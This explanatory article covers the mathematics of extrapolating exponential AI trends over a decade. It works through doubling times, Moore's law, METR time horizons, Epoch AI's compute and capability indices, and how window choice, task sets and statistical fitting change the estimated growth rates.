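# Using exponential trends to compare rates of AI progress over a decade

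## Exponential growth and what it adds up to in ten years

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Money at compound interest does this, and so do bacteria while food and space last. Several measures of computing have done it for decades. People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) use exponential growth to describe how fast the field moves. They take something measurable, such as the amount of computation that goes into a model, find how many months it has been taking to double, and extend that rate over ten years to get a figure like "a million-fold in a decade". The arithmetic is simple, but the results are easy to misjudge because compounding turns modest differences in growth rate into enormous differences in the ten-year total.

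Take the price-performance of AI chips, meaning the computing speed that a dollar buys. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, puts its growth since 2023 at 49% a year. Ten years at 49% do not add up to 490%. Each year's increase applies to everything the earlier years have already added, so ten factors of 1.49 multiply together, and the result is about 54, an increase of 5,300%. (The constant rate is itself a summary. Price-performance was nearly flat until the middle of 2024 and then roughly doubled, as buyers moved to a new generation of chips.)

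Percentages become clumsy once growth is fast, so most writers on AI give a doubling time instead: the time a quantity takes to double at a constant growth rate. If a quantity Q doubles every d months, then after t months

Q(t) = Q(0) × 2^(t/d)

since t/d is simply the number of doublings that fit into t months. Setting t to 12 and to 120 gives the two factors that matter here:

yearly factor = 2^(12/d)

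decade factor = 2^(120/d)

To go the other way, from a factor to a doubling time, one needs the base-2 logarithm, which counts how many doublings lead from 1 to a given number:

d = 12 / log₂(yearly factor) = 120 / log₂(decade factor)

Million-fold growth in ten years, for example, is almost exactly 20 doublings, which means doubling every six months, or quadrupling every year.

The third common unit is the order of magnitude, a factor of ten. One doubling is about 0.3 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's dashboard uses all three units to show that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or doubled every 5.2 months, or grown by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. These describe the same rate, but rounding makes their ten-year growth factors differ slightly. Fivefold growth a year compounds to a factor of 9.8 million, doubling every 5.2 months to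 8.8 million, and 0.7 orders of magnitude a year to 10 million.

A logarithmic scale also displays orders of magnitude. Equal distances on it represent equal multiples, so the step from 10 to 20 is as long as the step from 100 to 200. On an ordinary axis, where equal distances represent equal amounts, it is only as long as the step from 110 to 120. Exponential growth adds the same distance on a logarithmic axis every year, so it appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate.

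### Moore's law

Gordon Moore, then director of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, drew the best-known straight line in technology through five points for the years 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's short history *1965*. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) plotted the number of components per circuit at which each component cost least. A chip with fewer components spread the fixed cost of silicon and packaging over too few of them, while adding more made too many chips defective. The cheapest number was then 50 and had been growing by "roughly a factor of two per year". Moore called the longer term "a bit more uncertain" but saw no reason why the rate should not stay nearly constant for at least ten years, which gave 65,000 components by 1975.

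Fifty components doubled ten times make 51,200, so Moore's forecast looks slightly too high. It fits if one starts from a single transistor in 1959, as Moore himself later did, because sixteen yearly doublings make 65,536.

In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) found that complexity had indeed approximately doubled every year, and he split the 65,000-fold growth into its causes. Larger chips had contributed a factor of about 20 and finer lines a factor of about 32, or about 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called circuit and device cleverness, which largely meant using less of the surface for isolation and wiring. He expected the first two contributions to continue, but he thought the third was nearly exhausted and could add at most another factor of four. He therefore expected growth in complexity to slow to a doubling every two years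 by the end of the decade.

Moore's law today usually means this revised statement, that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Changing the doubling time from one year to two lowered the growth over a decade from a factor of 1,024 to a factor of 32. Yearly doubling from 65,000 components would have led to 67 million by 1985, but Moore now expected "several million". Popular accounts still mix the two versions. An April 2026 feature in The Indian Express, for example, describes a doubling roughly every year that held up for more than 50 years. Over 50 years, doubling every year multiplies a quantity by about a million billion, while doubling every two years multiplies it by about 34 million.

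### Four quantities in AI

Most comparisons of AI over a decade use one of four quantities, two that measure what goes into a model and two that measure what it can do.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI lists 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP for an image-recognition network from 2010 and estimates about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, which is roughly a trillion times as much. Training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year on average since 2010, mostly because of higher spending and partly because of better hardware. It measures effort, and a developer could in principle use all of it without producing a useful model.

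Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If a model trained with one year's methods needs 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain test score, and a model trained with the methods of two years later needs only 10^23, algorithmic efficiency has risen tenfold. Researchers can't measure it directly, so they infer it by comparing models that perform equally well, and the answer can depend on the performance level they pick. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. It is the amount of compute that someone using the base year's methods would have needed for the same result.

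The time horizon comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it with 170 tasks, the shortest of which take a person seconds (which of these four files is a shell script?) and the longest many hours. They paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, let AI models attempt them as well, and fitted a curve for each model:

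probability of success = σ((log h − log t) × β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. This horizon was 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for its o3 (2025). Requiring 80% success instead of 50% makes the horizons four to six times shorter.

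METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its current values, stresses that the time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long a model takes to do it. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR is running short of sufficiently difficult tasks, and marks values above 16 hours as unreliable with its current set.

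The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single score for each AI model, combining results from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests. Combining them is difficult because no model has been tested on every benchmark and old benchmarks become too easy to separate new models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, solves this with a statistical model that places the capability of AI models and the difficulty of benchmarks on one scale. An AI model that does well on hard benchmarks scores high on this scale. The approach resembles item response theory, which Epoch AI says educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams.

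The decade formula does not apply to the ECI because, unlike the other three quantities, the ECI has an arbitrary zero point. Epoch AI scaled it so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. It makes no sense to conclude that GPT-5 is 15% more capable, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as warm as 10. Differences between scores are meaningful, and a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150.

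### From doubling time to decade factor

For quantities that do double, the formula yields the following.

| Doubling time | Yearly factor | Doublings in ten years | Decade factor | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4 | 5 | 32 | 1.5 |
| 18 months | 1.6 | 6.7 | about 100 | 2.0 |
| 12 months | 2 | 10 | 1,024 | 3.0 |
| 7 months | 3.3 | 17.1 | about 145,000 | 5.2 |
| 6 months | 4 | 20 | about 1 million | 6.0 |
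| 4 months | 8 | 30 | about 1 billion | 9.0 |

The first row corresponds to the 1975 version of Moore's law, and the third to the 1965 version. The fourth row corresponds to METR's original estimate for the time horizon, and the last to the faster pace of recent models.

The doubling times in the table differ by a factor of six and the decade factors by a factor of more than 30 million. The reason is that the doubling time stands in the exponent. Taking logarithms of the formula gives

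log₂(decade factor) = 120/d

so that what varies in inverse proportion to the doubling time is the number of doublings, that is, the logarithm of the decade factor. Halving d doubles the number of doublings and therefore squares the decade factor. Going from 24 months to 12 takes 32 to 32², which is 1,024.

The same relation magnifies errors. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change is small by the usual standards of statistics, but it makes a large difference over ten years. For a doubling time of four months, 10% either way gives a range of 3.6 to 4.4 months. Over a decade, 3.6 months gives 33.3 doublings and a decade factor of about 11 billion, while 4.4 months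 gives 27.3 doublings and a factor of about 160 million, a 67-fold difference.

Slow trends are much less affected. Doubling times 10 per cent below and above 24 months give decade factors of 47 and 23, which differ by only a factor of two. As a rule of thumb, when the error in the doubling time is small, the percentage error in the decade factor is that error multiplied by the natural logarithm of the decade factor. The multiplier is about 3.5 for a quantity that grows 32-fold and about 21 for one that grows a billion-fold. The largest decade factors are therefore the least reliable, even if all the rates were measured equally well.

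Errors in an estimated growth rate also take time to become apparent. After one year, doubling times of 3.6 and 4.4 months produce 10-fold and 6.6-fold growth, which may be hard to tell apart with noisy measurements. Epoch AI's central estimate is that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Over ten years, the lower bound compounds to 1-million-fold growth and the upper bound to 60-million-fold. Even rounding matters. Kwa and colleagues fitted a doubling time of 207 days, which people quote as seven months (213 days). Over a decade, the unrounded figure gives growth of about 205,000-fold instead of 145,000-fold.

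Decade factors are still useful, but one should state them with a margin of error. "A billion-fold" suggests more precision than a four-month doubling time can support. "Nine orders of magnitude, give or take one" covers doubling times from 3.6 to 4.4 months and is much harder to misread.

### The last doubling, and the choice of scale

A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles ten times reaches 1,024. The first nine doublings take it from 1 to 512, adding 511, and the tenth adds 512. More generally, after n doublings the quantity is 2^n. The last doubling adds 2^(n−1) and all the earlier ones together add 2^(n−1) − 1, so the last doubling always adds more than all earlier growth combined, by exactly the starting amount.

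When doubling times are short, nearly all of a decade's growth comes near its end. If a quantity grows a million-fold in ten years, three quarters of the total increase falls in the tenth year, and someone who stops counting after nine years will report growth of 262,000-fold. At a doubling time of four months, the tenth year accounts for seven eighths of the increase, compared with about 30% at a doubling time of 24 months. The end date of a comparison therefore deserves nearly as much scrutiny as its growth rate. Including one more year, or one more record-breaking model at the end, can multiply the reported growth several times over without any change in the trend.

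Exponential growth also explains why people following a trend so often feel that the decisive moment is now. Training compute grows about fivefold a year. As long as that rate holds, each year's largest training run uses about four times as much compute as the largest runs of all previous years combined. An exponential curve has no bend where it "takes off". Moving along it by one doubling time has the same effect as doubling the numbers on the vertical axis, so every stretch of the curve has the same shape. The apparent bend depends on where the person drawing the chart sets the top of the axis.

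The same time horizons can give quite different impressions on an ordinary scale and a logarithmic one. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists five models: GPT-3.5 at about 30 seconds, GPT-4 at 4 minutes, o1 at 40 minutes, GPT-5 at 3 hours and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours. On an ordinary scale, in a chart ten centimetres high with Opus 4.6 at the top, GPT-5 is at two and a half centimetres, o1 at about half a centimetre and GPT-4 at half a millimetre, while GPT-3.5 is too low to tell apart from the axis. Almost all the progress seems to have come since the start of 2025. On a logarithmic scale of the same height, the four steps between models measure 2.9, 3.2, 2.1 and 1.9 centimetres, so the step from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 is the smallest, though it was by far the largest on the first chart.

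A logarithmic chart shows more clearly than an ordinary one whether progress is speeding up. On an ordinary scale, any exponential curve appears to accelerate, so a shortening doubling time is hard to spot. On a logarithmic scale, it bends the line upwards. Lee's series shows a tenfold gain over the 21 months from GPT-4 to o1 and a fourfold gain over the six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, so the average doubling time fell from about six months to three. However, Lee warns against making much of the Opus 4.6 result. METR's confidence interval for it runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection and too few remained to show the limit of its ability.

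Choosing which quantity to plot can also be an implicit choice of scale. According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which is a straight line on an ordinary axis. When the institute launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds (it may not), 14 points a year amount to 2.8 doublings, so a steady rise in ECI corresponds to a time horizon that grows about sevenfold each year. Which scale is apt depends on what a reader wants to know. A company pays for every unit of training compute, so the ordinary scale shows its costs. If each doubling of compute improves a model by the same amount, the logarithmic scale is closer to what the model's users will notice.

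### The steps inside a decade comparison

Anyone who claims that AI improves by some multiple in a decade has chosen a quantity, fitted a growth rate to it, compounded that rate over ten years and interpreted the result. The formulas above cover only the compounding, which is the only step nobody can reasonably dispute.

Using the time horizon as the quantity requires judgement about which success rate and which tasks to use. Going from 50% to 80% success lowers every horizon but hardly changes the doubling time in the data of Kwa and colleagues (204 days against 207). The choice of tasks can matter more. METR (2026), presenting an enlarged set of tasks, called the trend "somewhat sensitive to task composition", and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across the full range of paid work. The fitted rate also depends on the period chosen. Over a decade, the older doubling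 time of seven months gives growth by a factor of 145,000, and the recent one of about four months gives a factor of about a billion.

Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, ten years of growth at the slower rate would lead to tasks of 1.7 million hours. That is about 870 years of full-time work for one person, at the 167 working hours a month that Kwa and colleagues assume. The faster rate would lead to tasks of more than six million years of full-time work.

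Such a result would be hard to interpret. METR counts a piece of work as one task only if it is coherent and cannot be trivially split into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour problems do not make a thousand-hour task. No one can time a person on an 870-year task, and perhaps no such tasks exist. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated only to one-month tasks, which the trend would reach between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

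Equal growth in time horizons can reflect unequal progress, even within the range that METR has measured. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that a task's difficulty for a model rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, but rises nearly in proportion to that logarithm elsewhere. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore made a much easier advance than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold and cover the same distance on a logarithmic chart.

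## How the growth rate is estimated from data

A growth rate such as "doubling every seven months" comes from the slope of a straight line. An analyst chooses a set of AI models, takes the logarithm of each model's score, fits a line to those logarithms plotted against release date, and converts the slope into a doubling time. The mathematics is easy, but most of the steps allow several reasonable choices, and these can change the estimated growth over ten years by factors of millions.

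### From points to a slope

Two models are enough to show how the growth rate is estimated. In METR's January 2026 table, the first version of GPT-4 (March 2023) has a time horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) has one of 320 minutes, a 91-fold increase. The base-2 logarithm of 91 is 6.5, so the horizon doubled 6.5 times in 32 months, or about once every five months.

With more models, no single line passes through all the points. The usual remedy is least squares, which picks the line that keeps the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points as small as possible. If y is the base-2 logarithm of a model's horizon and t its release date in days, the slope of that line is

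b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

where t̄ and ȳ are averages over all the models. The slope counts doublings per day, so the doubling time is 1/b. The ECI needs no logarithm, and its slope is simply a number of points per year.

Because of the factor (t − t̄), the oldest and newest models affect the slope most, while models from the middle of the period hardly affect it. The newest models are also the ones METR can measure least precisely.

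METR estimates each horizon from a model's successes and failures, without using the model's release date. It uses release dates only afterward, to estimate the growth rate. Fithian points out that the exponential growth in the chart is therefore an empirical finding rather than an assumption of the method.

METR calculates the confidence interval around a doubling time by resampling its data. It draws task families at random from the existing ones, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It then does the same with the tasks in each family and the attempts at each task, and repeats the whole calculation of the doubling time. The spread of results over many draws indicates how much the estimate might have differed with other tasks. It does not reflect the uncertainty from the analyst's choice of models and years.

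### Which models count

METR fits its trend line only to models that had a longer time horizon on release than any model before them. In January 2026 these were 11 of the 14 models it had scored on its enlarged set of tasks. This rule suits the question of how fast the best available model improves, and it leaves out small, cheap models that nobody expected to lead. However, a difference far smaller than the measurement error can decide whether a model is included. The pseudonymous akimakimov, in *AGI Progress Journal*, lists GPT-5.3-Codex at 390 minutes in February 2026 and the older GPT-5.2 at 394. The error in either figure is far larger than four minutes, but on those figures GPT-5.3-Codex set no record and is excluded from the fit.

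Fitting only record-setting models also favours models whose scores are too high by chance. If two models are equally good, the one with the inflated score sets the record, and later models have to beat that score to count. When errors are larger for recent models, as they are in METR's data, this probably makes the line somewhat too steep. Fitting all models avoids the problem but measures something different, because the slope then depends on how many small models companies released each year. A compromise is to use only the main numbered releases of the leading companies.

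METR also makes an earlier selection when it decides which models to test. In September 2026, its page of current values listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon, and METR warned that the page was not a complete record. Models that companies use only internally are missing too, and including them can change the estimate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and notes that adding recent internal models raises the estimated speed-up in Anthropic's progress from about 1.7-fold to about 1.9-fold. He concedes that, with public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate.

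### Three windows on one dataset

The starting date affects METR's result more than any other choice. The table below shows the doubling times METR published in January 2026 for its older set of 170 tasks and its enlarged set of 228, with intervals in brackets where METR gave them. The decade factors come from the formula in the previous section.

| Models from | Older tasks | Decade factor | Enlarged tasks | Decade factor |
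|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 195.8 days (162–223) | about 400,000 | 196.5 days | about 400,000 |
| 2023 onwards | 165.3 days (129–211) | 4.5 million | 130.8 days (107–161) | 255 million |
| 2024 onwards | 108.9 days | 12 billion | 88.6 days | 2.6 trillion |

All three rates for the enlarged task set come from the same chart, but the fastest gives a decade growth factor 6.5 million times as large as the slowest. METR gave no interval for the fastest rate. For the middle rate, the interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which gives decade growth factors from 19 billion down to 7 million.

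Changing the tasks also had a large effect. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. On the new set, the horizons of the two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. Lower values at the start and higher values at the end both make the line steeper. The two-point calculation for GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of 5.6 months on the older tasks and five months on the new ones. METR described the change in the doubling time since 2023, from 165 days to 131, as 20% more rapid progress. But a doubling time that is a fifth shorter means a growth rate about a quarter higher, and 57 times as much growth over a decade.

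The long-run figure barely changed, but this is less reassuring than it looks. METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which would have required substantial changes to the software that lets a model use tools. It combined their old horizons with new ones for later models, so both versions of the trend line depend heavily on the same three early points.

The figures changed again within weeks, when METR added five models in February 2026, including Opus 4.6. akimakimov records that METR's official doubling times were then 182.7 days for the whole period and 122.6 days since 2023. These small revisions raise the projected growth over a decade from a factor of 400,000 to about a million on the whole-period trend, and from 255 million to about 930 million on the trend since 2023. For the period since 2024, akimakimov's own fit to record-setters gave 100 days, longer than METR's 89, while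 a fit to the last six months alone gave 45.5 days. Over a decade, a 45.5-day doubling time would mean growth by a factor of more than 10^24, which is a good reason not to extrapolate from six months of data.

In the summer of 2025 the same chart still showed a much milder acceleration. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 up to August, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. He concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than before. METR's later figure for the period since 2024, 109 or 89 days, is lower than his figures for both 2024 and 2025. Much of the difference therefore comes from models released after August 2025, the new tasks and how each analyst fitted the trend line.

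Short windows have an obvious attraction. If something changed in 2024, models from 2019 reveal little about the current pace. But they are also much less precise. For models spaced evenly over a window, the standard error of the slope is approximately

σ√12 / (T√n)

where T is the length of the window, n the number of models and σ the typical scatter around the line. Halving the window at the same pace of releases halves both T and n, and so makes the error 2.8 times as large.

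### How uncertain the newest horizons are

In early 2026 METR found an error in its analysis that affected old and new models differently. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the procedure that fitted each model's success curve contained an unintended penalty on steep curves, which flattened all the curves slightly. This tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, making the trend steeper. METR's correction on 3 March cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

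A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. Spread over two years of growth at the pace since 2024, it lengthens the doubling time from 88.6 days to about 92. The change would be hard to see on a chart, but it reduces the growth factor over a decade from 2.6 trillion to roughly 0.8 trillion.

The tasks themselves are a larger source of uncertainty. METR's tasks run from one second to about 30 hours, and few of them are long. People had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more under timed conditions, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates, and METR thinks one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of four. Running a model several times on each task doesn't make up for the shortage, because the model often gets the same result every time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded at every attempt on about a third and failed at every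 attempt on another third. The number of different tasks therefore matters more than the number of runs, and *How to game the METR plot* found only 14 tasks in the range of one to four hours that mattered most in 2025. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that a single task more or less could have changed the 14.5 hours measured for Opus 4.6 to 8 or 20.

The fitted curve can give a better model a shorter time horizon. METR took Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The results were now strictly better, yet the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. METR's formula predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures there flatten the curve, and it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, which shortens the estimated horizon.

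Leaving out the publicly available tasks makes a bigger difference. Most models' horizons change by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning tasks on which it did exceptionally well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR thinks the drop reflects how few tasks there are. Most of the reasonable alternatives METR tried also lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, though generally not beyond the published intervals.

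None of this contradicts ErnestScribbler's finding that the doubling time changes by less than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. In that reanalysis, the slope hardly changed when a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or when counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. Errors that grow with task length are more serious because they change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which cannot be tested with the public data. If it did, their times would be too short for a typical professional, the newest horizons would be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's estimate.

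The length of the window also matters, because an error in one horizon changes the estimated growth rate more when the window is short. The horizon doubled about 14 times between GPT-2 (two seconds) and Opus 4.6 (12 hours), so an error of a factor of two in the last horizon is one doubling in 14. From GPT-4 onwards, it is one in seven or eight. In a METR note of January 2026, one of the original paper's main authors wrote that many people overstate the precision of the measurements. This does the most harm when rates are estimated over short windows.

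### METR's longer tasks

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's next round of results, published on 20 November 2026. The new task collection includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

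These second-hand figures allow a rough test of the three windows. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025, the rate since 2019 would have led to about 14 hours by September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra. The rate since 2023 would have led to 24 hours, and the rate since 2024 to 49. A work week is about 40 hours, so the rate since 2024 came closest and the rate since 2019 was far too slow. However, the comparison mixes two sets of tasks and is sensitive to the starting point. Growth from Opus 4.5 to 40 hours implies a doubling time of 3.2 months, while growth from Opus 4.6's 12 hours implies 4 months.

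A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, would multiply horizons by about 11 billion over a decade. METR's fastest rate from ten months earlier would multiply them by 2.6 trillion. Both rates are consistent with horizons recently doubling every three or four months, but their ten-year results differ by a factor of more than 200.

The update also included tasks that call for judgement, and the models did much worse on these. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A trend line fitted to automatically scored tasks can't show how fast this kind of ability is growing.

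### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examines whether the faster recent rate reflects a real change. It compares several curves fitted to past data by how well each would have predicted the capabilities of later AI models. This is a stricter test than checking how closely each curve matches the data it was fitted to, because a flexible curve can match noise in old data and then predict new data poorly.

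The study used four measures of capability:

- the ECI, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, on the enlarged tasks
- an index that Epoch AI built from individual questions in several mathematics benchmarks
- a similar index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code

Epoch AI prepared four versions of each measure. One kept only the record-setting models, and another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into a daily series, one by holding the best score constant until the next record and the other by drawing a straight line between records. Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each version, with score as a function of time in years.

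| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | one constant rate |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | a jump, a new rate or both |
| Piecewise linear | one line, or two that meet at a break | at most one change of rate |
| Log-augmented | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | a rate that rises by equal amounts |
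| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, p > 1 | acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | a rate whose increases themselves compound |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | an infinite score at the date t₀ |

The fits use the logarithm of the time horizon, so the straight line in the first row represents ordinary exponential growth. The curve labeled "exponential" would mean that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

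The test, expanding-window cross-validation, simulates a forecaster who updates with each new AI model. For METR's data, Epoch AI first fitted all eight curves to models released up to January 2024, predicted the later ones and recorded the errors. It then added one more model to the fitting data and repeated the process until no models were left. It measured errors for the next model and at 3, 6, 9 and 12 months ahead, and had decided beforehand to use the six-month error as the main measure.

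For the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, assuming a constant growth rate since 2023 gave worse predictions than assuming an accelerating one. Fitting separate trends to reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, and to other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast. If that difference in rate lasted, a trend that would have produced thousand-fold growth in ten years would instead produce between a million-fold and a billion-fold. These conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data.

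WeirdML was the exception, with a single straight line predicting best. Its models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. Another possible explanation is that WeirdML covers only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, which may be too little to reveal a change of pace.

The study provides good evidence that progress sped up on the measures it used, but the size of the change and how widely the finding applies remain open. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the split, and Epoch AI says it cannot determine a precise growth rate. Those curves are close together over six months but diverge widely over ten years, and the hyperbolic one may reach infinity before the tenth year. Epoch AI tested the ranking of the curves by dropping single models or blocks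 of data and checking whether a different curve ranked first, but it describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test. The many error figures are also less informative than their number suggests, because they come from repeatedly predicting the same few later models.

The three measures that show acceleration are also not independent, because all of them rely heavily on mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in these fields automatically, which suits them to reinforcement learning, the training method that rewards a model for correct results, and companies have worked hard on both fields. An earlier comparison, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), found horizons doubling every two to six months in software, mathematics contests and science questions. This broadens the evidence somewhat, but these tasks still have definite answers.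 Progress in work that is hard to check may not have accelerated.

The cause is also uncertain. Within a few months, companies began training models to reason, relied much more on reinforcement learning and let models use more computation for each answer. The benchmark scores cannot show how much each change contributed.

### Breaks, jumps and release dates

An analyst who suspects a change of pace usually looks at the chart, finds the date where the line seems to bend and fits a new line from there. The interval for the new slope is then calculated as if the date had been known in advance. If growth never changed and an analyst tested 20 possible dates, each with a 5% chance of showing a false break, the chance of finding at least one would be 64% if the tests were independent. Tests of neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%.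 Epoch AI guards against needless breaks in its piecewise curve by using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that improves with a closer fit and worsens with each extra parameter. However, this does not add the uncertainty about the date to the interval for the slope.

The ECI is an example of how roughly the data date such a change. Epoch AI estimates that the faster trend began in April 2024 and that the index has since grown by about 15 points a year, around 90% faster than before. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, remarks that people were saying at the time that training ever larger models had stopped producing worthwhile gains. April 2024 was also months before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. Either the estimated date is several months off or reasoning models are not the whole explanation. The estimate of the faster pace has held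 up better than the estimate of when it began. Epoch AI later estimated growth of 14 points a year since September 2024, using data that included models from 2026, which could not have influenced the original choice of a break.

A one-off jump can also look like a higher growth rate. Suppose a quantity doubles every 200 days for two years, except for a fourfold jump halfway through. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced points gives a doubling time of 110 days. Over a decade, that rate would produce about 10 billion-fold growth, while the true process, including the jump, would produce 1.3 million-fold growth. Epoch AI's split allows for both a jump and a new slope, which is a strong reason to prefer it to a single line fitted from 2023 or 2024.

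Frequent releases can also make progress look faster than it is. GPT-4 led the field alone from early 2023 to early 2024, and twenty different models have held the lead since, according to One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*. But a company that releases one model a year, four times as good as the last, improves as fast as one that releases a model every three months, each 1.4 times as good as the last. The second company just sets four times as many records. A regression that treats each release as one point also gives more weight to years with many releases. Epoch AI removed this effect by using a daily series with straight lines between records, and still found the acceleration.

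That correction does not help if companies release finished models sooner. If a company cuts the delay between finishing a model and releasing it from six months to three over a year, its releases that year cover 15 months of development, so its progress appears 25% faster than it was. The effect ends when the delay stops shrinking, but a ten-year extrapolation would compound it every year.

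## Multiplying the trends in hardware, spending and algorithms

Each growth rate so far describes one quantity. The largest ten-year figures usually come from multiplying the growth of several, because chips get cheaper while companies spend more on them and researchers get more out of each operation. If one quantity doubles in a year and another triples, their product grows sixfold. Orders of magnitude are logarithms, so they add when growth factors multiply. If computing power and algorithms each contribute half an order of magnitude a year, the total is one order of magnitude, or tenfold growth, a year.

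### Effective compute as a product

A developer who spends S dollars on a training run and gets P operations for each dollar uses training compute of C = S × P. If algorithmic efficiency has risen A-fold since the base year, effective compute is

E = C × A = S × P × A

With g for growth in orders of magnitude a year and d for doubling time, the rates combine as

g(E) = g(S) + g(P) + g(A)

1/d(E) = 1/d(S) + 1/d(P) + 1/d(A)

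so when all three factors grow, their product doubles sooner than any one of them.

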